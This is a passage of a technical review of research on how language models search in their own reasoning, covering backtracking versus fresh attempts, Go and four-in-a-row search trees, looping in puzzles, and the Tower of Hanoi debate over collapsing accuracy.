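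Writing out the search helps models solve larger problems, though not reliably. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained models on grids of up to 10 × 10 cells and tested them on grids of up to 20 × 20. Models that wrote only the route as their working failed on most of the larger grids. Those that wrote out the whole tree of possible moves and then traced the route back did better, and still solved more than 20% of problems with descriptions of 1,200 tokens, about twice the longest in training. Prompting alone did not produce this behavior.

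### Backtracking or starting again

When one line of search fails, a model can backtrack to an earlier state or start again. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison favored backtracking, but the backtracking model could write much more text. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two approaches at equal computation. They trained small models from scratch, some on depth-first searches and others only on correct solutions. The search models wrote one long search per puzzle, while the solution models wrote many short answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right.

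The computation needed for a search grows faster than its length, because the model attends to all the earlier tokens when it generates each new one. By Qin and colleagues' formula, their 17-million-parameter model uses as many arithmetic operations for one 4,096-token search as for eleven 512-token answers, although the search is only eight times as long as one answer.

At equal computation, fresh attempts did better in Countdown and backtracking did better in Sudoku. Qin and colleagues found several reasons for the difference.

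The Countdown model was limited by the searches it copied. Depth-first search had solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and the model tended to make as many mistakes as depth-first search did on the same puzzles. Larger models trained on the same searches did no better. The solution models, which had no search to copy, usually found an answer within ten attempts. In Sudoku, the program that wrote the training searches solved about 98% of the puzzles, so copying it could help the model much more.

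The Countdown searches were also longer than necessary. When Qin and colleagues left one step out of the written searches, the model could do that step within a single pass. It then solved 124 of 200 test puzzles instead of 102, about as many as the solution model.

The depth of the problem also matters. Starting again wastes little work in a three-move puzzle, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and a fresh attempt discards every cell the model has already filled in correctly. To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues joined Countdown puzzles in pairs, so that the model had to solve one before the other. The advantage of fresh attempts shrank and in some cases reversed. Filling in ten extra cells in each Sudoku reduced the advantage of backtracking for a 38-million-parameter model, but the result for a smaller model was unclear.

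After reinforcement learning, the search model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles, more than the program it had learned from, and its searches became less like that program's. The solution model improved to about 42% on its first attempt, but its answers became so similar that further attempts added little. The limits of copying therefore apply mainly to models trained only to copy, and most reasoning models have had other training as well.

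Fresh attempts also benefited from a perfect checker, which many tasks lack. When Qin and colleagues instead used the Countdown solution model's most common answer, the model did about as well as it had with a single attempt.

Experiments with full-size reasoning models have had mixed results. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent answers with a series in which the model sees its previous answers before trying again. Independent answers did better on competition mathematics and programming in models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

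The main cause seems to be that a model explores less once it has seen an answer. In one series, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer twice in a row with almost the same explanation. Adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code made no noticeable difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so long input was not the problem. But Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, and the models wrote much less reasoning when they could see earlier ones, so the independent answers used more computation.

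*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also found that independent attempts worked better. Splitting a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens among several attempts gave about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly prompting the model to continue one line of reasoning. But the prompting forced the model to keep going after it would have stopped, which may work less well than backtracking it has learned to do.

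*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In tests on several openly available models, successive attempts that each refined the last did better than a vote among independent attempts when both used the same amount of computation.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on coding problems, using some of each problem's tests to choose among attempts. On one benchmark, the accuracy of eight attempts without reasoning was within 0.2 percentage points of one attempt with reasoning, and the eight attempts took less than half the time and energy. On another, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and took similar time and energy. Neither approach was better on every benchmark.

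The depth of the task explains some of this disagreement. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Voting among independent answers from Google's Gemma 3 helped only slightly, while written reasoning of the same total length helped a great deal. Independent attempts can't build on each other, so they help least when a single attempt is too short to complete the chain of steps.

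## Search trees recovered from reasoning: Go and four-in-a-row

A model trained to write search trees, like the chess model above, uses a fixed format that a program can parse, but reasoning models write ordinary prose, with remarks like "wait, what if I play there instead?" Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the tree from the text before they can measure how many states the model considered and how well it chose among them.

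### Turning prose into a tree

Researchers usually have a second language model extract the search tree from the reasoning. For example, if a player writes, "I could play (2,4), and they would answer at (1,3) or (2,2). Or I could play (0,3)," the extracted tree has two first moves, (2,4) and (0,3), with two replies below (2,4).

An ordinary program can find the coordinates in a reasoning trace but can't tell which of them are moves the model is considering. Chen, Li and colleagues tested such a program on four-in-a-row traces in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. The program picked out an average of 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human annotator marked only 6.3 considered moves. Many of the other coordinates described pieces already on the board.

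Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-5, and compared its trees with handmade ones for 140 traces. They measured similarity as 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (size of the larger tree), and the average was 0.956. The two trees were identical for 75% of the traces, and when they differed, it was typically by a single node. GPT-5 found 97% of the first moves but only 84% of the moves at depth four. It added wrong nodes about as often as it missed real ones, so the number of nodes at each depth was nearly right.

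In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from known trees instead. They designed 82 trees for the Game of 24, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning to match each one, and corrected the results by hand. An extractor that also used Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered trees with a similarity of 0.94 to the originals. Trees are probably harder to recover from real traces, since here the same model wrote most of the text it later read. On real solutions to mathematics problems, human judges accepted about 80% of single extractions.

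These checks show that the trees match the text, but they can't show that the text records everything the model computed or that the model used what it wrote.

### Go problems with four candidates or none

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. In a life-and-death problem, the solver has to find the move that saves or kills a particular group. The first move has to work against the opponent's best reply, so solving the problem usually means comparing several sequences of moves.

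*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 600 of these problems, divided equally among three difficulty levels. The main solution averages 2.8 moves on easy problems, 6.6 on medium ones and 11.9 on hard ones. In one version, the prompt offers four candidate first moves, while in the other the model has to come up with its own.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the trees. Two human experts checked 300 of them and agreed with 93% to 98% of its decisions, depending on the feature. They disagreed most often about whether a line had ended in success or failure.

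Bai and colleagues summarize each tree in a Search Efficiency score:

Search Efficiency = 100 × [0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R)]

- W is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves.
- F is 1 if the model explored the right first move before any other, and 0 if it didn't.
- R measures how late the right move came up. It is the number of candidates explored before the right one, divided by the total number of candidates explored. If the model never explored the right move, R is 1.

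(The printed formula for R counts nodes instead of candidates, but this could give values above 1, which the definition rules out.)

Suppose a model explores three first moves, and the right one comes second. The tree has ten nodes below the starting position, four of them under the right move. Then W is 0.6, F is 0 and R is 1/3, so the score is 20 + 0 + 13.3 = 33.3.

A solver that gives four candidate moves equal attention in random order scores 32.5 on average. One that examines only the right move scores 100, even if it recognized the answer without searching. One that examines the right move first, then spends as much effort refuting each of the other three, scores 62.5.

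The score therefore depends heavily on how good the solver's first guess is, and it penalizes checking alternatives, which a solver that doesn't know the answer may need to do. Across models and conditions, the score's correlation with accuracy is 0.91. Bai and colleagues take this as support for the score, but some correlation is expected because a model that recognizes the right move will do well on both measures.

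### Language models against two Go programs

For comparison, Bai and colleagues ran half of the problems through a plain Monte Carlo tree search that started with no preference among moves, and through KataGo, a strong Go program whose neural network guides its search. Each program had 200 rounds of search per problem, called playouts for the plain search and visits for KataGo.

The table shows results without candidates. The language models' accuracy is an average over several ways of presenting the board, such as coordinates and images, but the scores come from the coordinate version alone.

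| Solver | Easy: right move | Easy: score | Hard: right move | Hard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 27.8% | 26.4 | 4.4% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15.8% | 19.5 | 7.2% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.0% | 19.1 | 5.3% | 7.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 65.0% | 46.6 | 19.0% | 15.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 5.0% | 13.1 | 1.0% | 13.4 |
| KataGo | 49.0% | 53.3 | 43.0% | 41.5 |

On easy problems, Gemini found the right move more often than KataGo but had a lower efficiency score. On hard problems, KataGo was more than twice as accurate as Gemini. KataGo's accuracy dropped by 6 percentage points from easy to hard problems, and Gemini's by 46.

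Gemini's lead on the easy problems may have little to do with search. KataGo got 97% of them right when it had to choose among four candidates, the right move and nearby wrong ones. But KataGo is built to win whole games, so when it was free to play anywhere, it may have chosen a move in another part of the board. Bai and colleagues saw this behavior in Logos, a language model specialized in Go, and left Logos out of the comparison.

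The plain tree search had far too few playouts for the version without candidates. It had 200 to divide among roughly 50 to 65 possible first moves, which allowed only three or four for each. Its 1% accuracy on hard problems is about what random choice would give. Bai and colleagues conclude that most language models are much closer to unguided search than to KataGo, but this comparison depends on the choice of 200 playouts.

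On hard problems, the plain tree search also had a higher efficiency score than Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek-R1, although it found the right move less often. About 12 of its 13.4 points came from the R term. It eventually tried every first move, whereas the language models often never considered the right one.

With four candidate moves in the prompt, the language models chose correctly on 26% to 34% of the hard problems, compared with just over a quarter for random choice. Their efficiency scores ranged from 31 to 37, close to the 32.5 of a solver with no preference. These results give little evidence that the models searched effectively on hard problems, even when the prompt included the right move. Gemini and Kimi did better on easy problems with candidates, choosing correctly on 80% and 52% of them.

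The models' choice of move also depended on how the board was presented. In a small test, Bai and colleagues rotated the board by 180 degrees, which doesn't change the problem, and asked the models for an immediate answer. The models chose the equivalent move only 60% of the time.

### Tokens per node

The language models wrote a great deal of text for each node in their trees. The table covers hard problems without candidates.

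| Model | Tokens written | Nodes in the tree | Tokens per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31,800 | 26.8 | 1,197 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 18,900 | 25.0 | 794 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14,000 | 21.1 | 691 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,600 | 16.2 | 206 |

Kimi's average is very close to its limit of about 32,000 tokens, so many of its attempts probably ended before it could answer, which would partly explain its 4.4% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Bai and colleagues classify as a non-reasoning model, wrote less than a fifth as much as DeepSeek-R1 and did about as well, with 6.3% correct.

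Gemini's figure of only 86 tokens per node comes from summaries of its reasoning, because Google doesn't provide the full text. The number of tokens it actually used is unknown, so the figure doesn't show that it needed fewer tokens to search. A summary may also leave out abandoned lines, which would raise the efficiency score.

Playouts and tokens aren't equivalent either, because every token takes a full pass through a large neural network and a playout in the plain program takes none. Even the nodes differ, because the plain program adds every available local move when it expands a position. After 200 playouts on a hard problem, its tree has about 11,000 nodes, most of which it has never examined. (A later section converts tokens per node into computation.)

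### How far ahead models look in four-in-a-row

Models may have learned from the large literature on Go. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row because less has been written about it. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, which gave 9,696 traces. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player, and model averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research put the figure for human players at 4 to 6 plies, rising with expertise.

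Researchers estimated the human figure by fitting a model of search to the moves people played, whereas the figure for language models is based only on moves written in the text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

The trees were also sparse. The 140 handmade trees contained 800 candidate first moves but only 186 replies by the opponent, so the models looked at a reply to fewer than one candidate in four.

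Models with larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. The earlier finding that wins were associated with considering more first moves, and not with looking deeper, is based on only 14 models. Those that considered more first moves also tended to look deeper, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit from depth.

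### A myopic player and a full-tree player

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the deeper moves in a trace affected the move the model played. They wrote a formula that gives any position a value, based mainly on each side's pairs, threes and fours in a row and how close its pieces are to the center. They built two simple players that apply this formula to the extracted tree.

The myopic player values each first move by the position right after it and ignores everything below. The full-tree player uses minimax, working back from the ends of the written lines as the chess model did and assuming best play by both sides. In this example, the two players choose different moves:

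| First move | Value right after it | Values after the opponent's replies | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 or 4 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

The myopic player prefers A because 5 is more than 3. The full-tree player expects the opponent to answer A with the reply worth −4, so it prefers B. Both players choose each move with probability proportional to e raised to its value, so the myopic player chooses A about 88% of the time and the full-tree player less than 1% of the time. If a language model with this tree plays A, that is strong evidence that it chooses moves like the myopic player.

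Chen and colleagues left out one model that had too little data and fitted the formula separately for each of the other 13. The myopic player predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree player did. When the two players made different predictions and one was right, the myopic player was right 1,236 times and the full-tree player 512 times.

They also tried a mixture, (1 − γ) × (value right after the move) + γ × (value from the replies). In the example, the mixture switches from A to B when γ exceeds 0.25. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, earlier research had found that a tree-search model predicted human players' moves better than a myopic one did.

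### Deleting parts of the trace

Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models, gave each model its edited trace, and had it choose a move again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't repeat it. The table shows how often the move changed.

| Also removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discussion of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
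| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| The longest discussion of another move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affected the choice of move, because removing all discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice. Restoring the paragraphs about first moves reversed almost all of this effect, while restoring paragraphs about replies lowered the share of choices that changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

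### Is the look-ahead really unused?

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models write out deeper lines but don't act on them. But their comparison between the two players would be misleading if the formula for valuing positions were wrong. To check this, they simulated moves from each player, and their method could identify which player had made them for 12 of the 13 models. They also replaced the formula with a more general one that counts every combination of pieces in each line of four cells. The myopic player still did better for every model, but γ was no longer close to zero for three of them (0.21, 0.23 and 0.44), so these models may make some use of deeper moves.

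The full-tree player has a problem that neither check solves. If the language model wrote a reply to a move, the player evaluates the position after that reply. Otherwise, it evaluates the position before the opponent has answered. A position usually looks worse once the opponent has moved, so the full-tree player may undervalue the moves that the model examined most carefully, which are probably often its favorites. The original formula adjusts for whose turn it is, which may correct some of this. The results are good evidence against plain minimax on the written tree, but a model could use a reply in other ways, such as checking that a promising move doesn't lose immediately.

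The deletion test doesn't rely on any formula, but it has a different weakness. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict reached by looking ahead, such as "so (2,4) is safe." Deleting the look-ahead afterward leaves this verdict in place. The test shows that the deeper lines are unnecessary once the verdicts are written. To find out whether the lines shaped the verdicts, researchers would have to delete the lines before the model writes a verdict, then let it continue.

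Models may also look ahead without writing it down. When all discussion of the chosen move was removed, the three models still played it 40% to 68% of the time, so they could often work it out from the board and the remaining text. A remark that the opponent has three in a row and needs one more cell is a form of look-ahead, but the extraction treats it as a description of the board. The myopic player's formula also counts threes in a row, so it takes immediate threats of this kind into account. The figure of 1.78 plies covers only the look-ahead that the models wrote down, so it may understate how far ahead they looked.

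Deeper written lines probably have little direct influence on the final move in this game, at least for most of these models. If so, much of the text that resembles deep search uses computation without improving the move. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring the deeper lines may even be sensible, because a model may track the board less reliably with each imagined move.

Unused reasoning is common in other tasks too. Zhai (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut off correct solutions to mathematics problems at progressively earlier points and made the model answer immediately. Across four models and two benchmarks, Zhai could remove the last 61% to 93% of the steps without changing the answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the typical solution needed only its first step. These models could probably have solved many of the problems with almost no written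 work, so the result may not apply to problems that require a search.

### Revisits, loops and dead ends

Several studies have found that reasoning models often return to states they have already tried. *SokoBench* (2026) tested models on simple Sokoban corridors, where the possible positions lie almost in a line. Models still kept proposing the same moves until they ran out of tokens.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes similar failures in the Game of 24. Given 2, 8, 12 and 13, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19. QwQ-32B switched about 90 times between two unfinished ideas and never gave an answer.

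Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if every step follows the rules, it reaches a solution, and it contains no unnecessary states. This standard is too strict. Their definition of a valid step requires each state to follow directly from the one before, but depth-first search jumps to another branch after a dead end, and breadth-first search switches branches constantly. A careful search that runs out of time before it finds a solution would also fail the standard.

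Their argument about skipped branches is more useful. Suppose a solution lies d choices deep in a tree, and at each choice the model has a probability q of not overlooking the right branch. With m solutions, Lu and colleagues give the chance of finding at least one as

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

If q is 0.98 and there is one solution, the chance of finding it is 83% at a depth of 10 and 37% at a depth of 50. With four solutions, the chance of finding at least one is 99.9% at a depth of 10, 84% at 50 and 44% at 100. A model that occasionally skips branches can therefore look almost perfect on shallow puzzles with several solutions. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but in a real tree they may share early branches, in which case extra solutions would help less.

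Lu and colleagues also asked six models, including OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six missed more as the number of orderings grew, and smaller models declined faster. More orderings also make the answer longer, so some of the decline on large sets may come from limits on output length.

Looping depends partly on how a model chooses each token. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how many failed attempts at AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, kept resuming from a point the model had already found to be wrong. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share was 83% when it always chose the most probable next token and 48% when it chose with some randomness. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 52% and 38%.

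They may not be the main source of waste either. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the state of the search at every step of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. A language model labels what each step does, then an ordinary program updates the tree and calculates whether a solution is still reachable.

In 82% of the Game of 24 traces, the model returned to an idea it had already rejected, nearly always without noting the return. About a fifth of these returns were to ideas it had wrongly rejected, so returning wasn't necessarily a mistake. Repetition of all kinds took up less than 9% of the tokens. Removing every repeated step would have left enough room to finish only 1.3% of the attempts that ran out of tokens on puzzles the model had solved in another attempt.

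Dead ends took up much more space, accounting for 32% of the tokens in attempts that finished and 46% in attempts that ran out of room. But a search can't avoid every dead end, since 29 of the 36 first moves in the earlier example can't reach 24. A large share of tokens spent on dead ends shows that the search was poorly guided, not that it was disorganized.

The model's clearest failure was to keep searching after it had found a solution. In 31% of the failed attempts, it had already written a correct complete solution, and in most of these cases it then gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

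Li and colleagues also counted how often the model abandoned an idea that could still have worked. This happened in 60% of the Game of 24 traces, and the model returned to the idea about 71% of the time. These numbers are less certain, because human experts who reviewed steps the system had flagged as this kind of mistake, across three tasks, agreed with only 32% of the flags.

### Wider searches and a possible cause in training

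Even a poorly organized search can be better than none. Zeng and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with the ordinary models they were built from. In the Game of 24, the reasoning models solved more puzzles mainly because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, while about the same share of tries succeeded. The reasoning models also repeated themselves more and were more likely to keep going after they had found an answer.

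Zeng and colleagues then had QwQ-32B answer each puzzle three times. They chose the trace with the largest jumps between successive attempted solutions, measured along the tree, without checking which answer was correct. This raised accuracy to 82%, compared with 76% for a majority vote. This result, like the link between first moves and wins in four-in-a-row, suggests that breadth helps current models.

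Training may be one reason models commit to a branch too early. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find a path through a graph. At the first fork, nothing nearby showed which branch led to the target, and the training examples contained only the correct path. As training continued, the models became very confident at the fork, and about equally confident whether they chose the right branch or the wrong one. Their first answers improved, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right eventually fell.

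When Nguyen and colleagues reversed the examples so that each path ran from the target back to the start, the models no longer had to make a choice and became almost perfect. The experiment measured variety across separate answers rather than within one trace, but it still suggests why a model might explore too little. If its training examples show only the branch that worked, it isn't trained to recognize that a choice is uncertain and that the other branch may be worth trying.

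## Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over collapsing accuracy

A model that searches in its own text has to choose good branches and carry out a long procedure without losing its place. The Tower of Hanoi tests only the second skill, because a solver who knows the rule for choosing each move never has to search. In 2025, the puzzle became the best-known example in a dispute over whether reasoning models really reason.

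### The puzzle and its rule

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and N disks of different sizes, with disk 1 the smallest. The disks start on peg A in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on top of a smaller one.

The recursive solution moves N disks from peg A to peg C by moving the top N − 1 disks to B, then the largest disk to C, and then the N − 1 disks from B to C. If T(N) is the number of moves, then T(1) = 1 and T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, which gives T(N) = 2^N − 1. As *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) explains, no solution can be shorter, because all the smaller disks must move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then move again to stack on top of it.

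Three disks take seven moves. The table lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| 1. Disk 1 to C | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1 to B | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4. Disk 3 to C | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 to C | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 to C | | | 3, 2, 1 |

Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and twenty take 1,048,575.

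A solver can also find each move without recursion. Disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On every even-numbered turn, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. A program without either rule could still search, since ten disks have only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The researchers work at Apple, and they presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The other puzzles were:

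- Checker Jumping: N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row, with one empty cell between them. They have to swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other color, and they can't move backward. This takes N² jumps, because every red checker must pass every blue one, and 2N slides.
- River Crossing: N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
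- Blocks World: the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made an answer wrong. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

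On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was almost perfect with five disks, but its accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and in none with nine. The models also mostly failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color and River Crossing with three pairs, even though these puzzles take far fewer moves (24 and 11).

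The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but then wrote less as they approached the point of collapse, although most attempts were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the test design had caused most of these failures. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write:

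| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

A list of moves for 13 disks can't fit in 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. Even 12 disks may be too many, because the prompt requires the model to write out the complete list whenever it explores a solution in its reasoning. Doing this once and then repeating the list in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens.

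The limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen first calculated a maximum of six or seven disks by assuming that a model rewrites its whole list after every move, but commenters pointed out that models don't do this. The revised reply argues that models choose to stop early. It cites a Tower of Hanoi answer in which a model gave the start of the pattern and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

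Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, it comes around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. This is a good reply, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so length can't have been the main problem. When they had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory of the moves, the pair began to struggle at four disks, usually because they got stuck in loops of legal moves.

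On the hardest puzzles, one model working alone produced less reasoning per request, but the amount stayed high when two models took turns. The drop therefore depends at least partly on the setup, which makes it weaker evidence of a fundamental limit.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles, but a boat that size can't get six or more pairs across. They had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. In the revised paper, they consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and reply that most models were already failing at three pairs.

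River Crossing with three pairs and a two-person boat has at most 2⁷ = 128 states, including those that break the rules, because each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank. Shojaee and colleagues note that this search space is much smaller than that of the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and suggest that the training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing. They may be right about the training data, but comparing the search spaces is misleading because a model that can apply the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search.

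Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, which can be used to solve puzzles with at most three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because solving the puzzle requires no search. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and these two steps repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Each actor is always with their own agent, so nobody can break the rule.

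Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have far shorter solutions but no such simple pattern, so they were the ones where Gemini most needed to search. The five-pair puzzle has at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, which a breadth-first program could search almost instantly.

### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had tested. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out the moves would have taken about 330,000.

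Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is a standard one that models have probably seen in training, so writing it is little evidence that they can carry out the steps. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in Communications of the ACM, also defends the Apple paper. It concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but argues that people invented computers to do this kind of tedious work.

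The program is good evidence that the models knew the rule, even if they had memorized it, so they probably didn't fail on long lists because they couldn't find a solution. But in-context search also requires a model to carry out many dependent steps in its own text, and a model can write a correct program without being able to do that.

### Following a supplied algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then included a solution algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same point.

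This isn't very surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models probably already knew the algorithm. To answer that objection, Shojaee and colleagues ran the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement.

However, the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a backtracking search. The model has to try sliding and jumping with each checker and go back when a line of moves fails, with no rule for picking the right move. Following the algorithm takes as much searching as solving the puzzle by backtracking without the instructions. The result is still relevant to in-context search, because instructions for a complete search didn't noticeably help even though four checkers of each color have at most 9 × 70 = 630 arrangements. Shojaee and colleagues don't report whether the models tried to follow the instructions.

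### Losing track of the disks

In one comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solutions to both puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, so the early moves were no harder with twelve disks. Claude evidently carried out the same procedure inconsistently.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to move disk 5 from A to C. Disk 5 had already moved to C on move 16, and the next move should have been disk 1's. The model made 40 more invalid moves and, after move 63, output a statement that it had finished. Seven disks require at least 127 moves, while 63 is the minimum for six.

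Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't seem to be the main cause of such errors. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. But the most probable token can be wrong, so the result doesn't rule out a buildup of small errors.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation of that kind. In their account, a transformer's attention is slightly inaccurate, and the inaccuracies add up as it processes many similar tokens. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. In one simple case, their formula for accuracy becomes

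accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. Suppose a model solves seven disks 80% of the time, and c is the number of moves. The formula then gives 99.9% for six disks, 33% for eight, 9% for nine and 2% for ten. Accuracy seems to collapse suddenly, but only because each extra disk doubles the length of the task.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well, but deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. The good fit shows that a sharp drop in accuracy needn't mean that a model has stopped reasoning, but it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, because other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

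### A million moves, one at a time

If models go wrong because errors build up over a long text, splitting the work into shorter tasks should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea by using separate model calls for every move. Their system, MAKER, correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

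Each call gives GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, the current position, the previous move and the non-recursive rule. The model writes the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and repeats the call until one answer has appeared three more times than any other.

If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a vote with a margin of k with probability

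1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The error rate for short answers was about one in 1,000. If errors were independent and occurred at exactly that rate, the chance of completing all 20 disks would be practically zero without voting, about 35% with a voting margin of two, and 99.9% with a margin of three.

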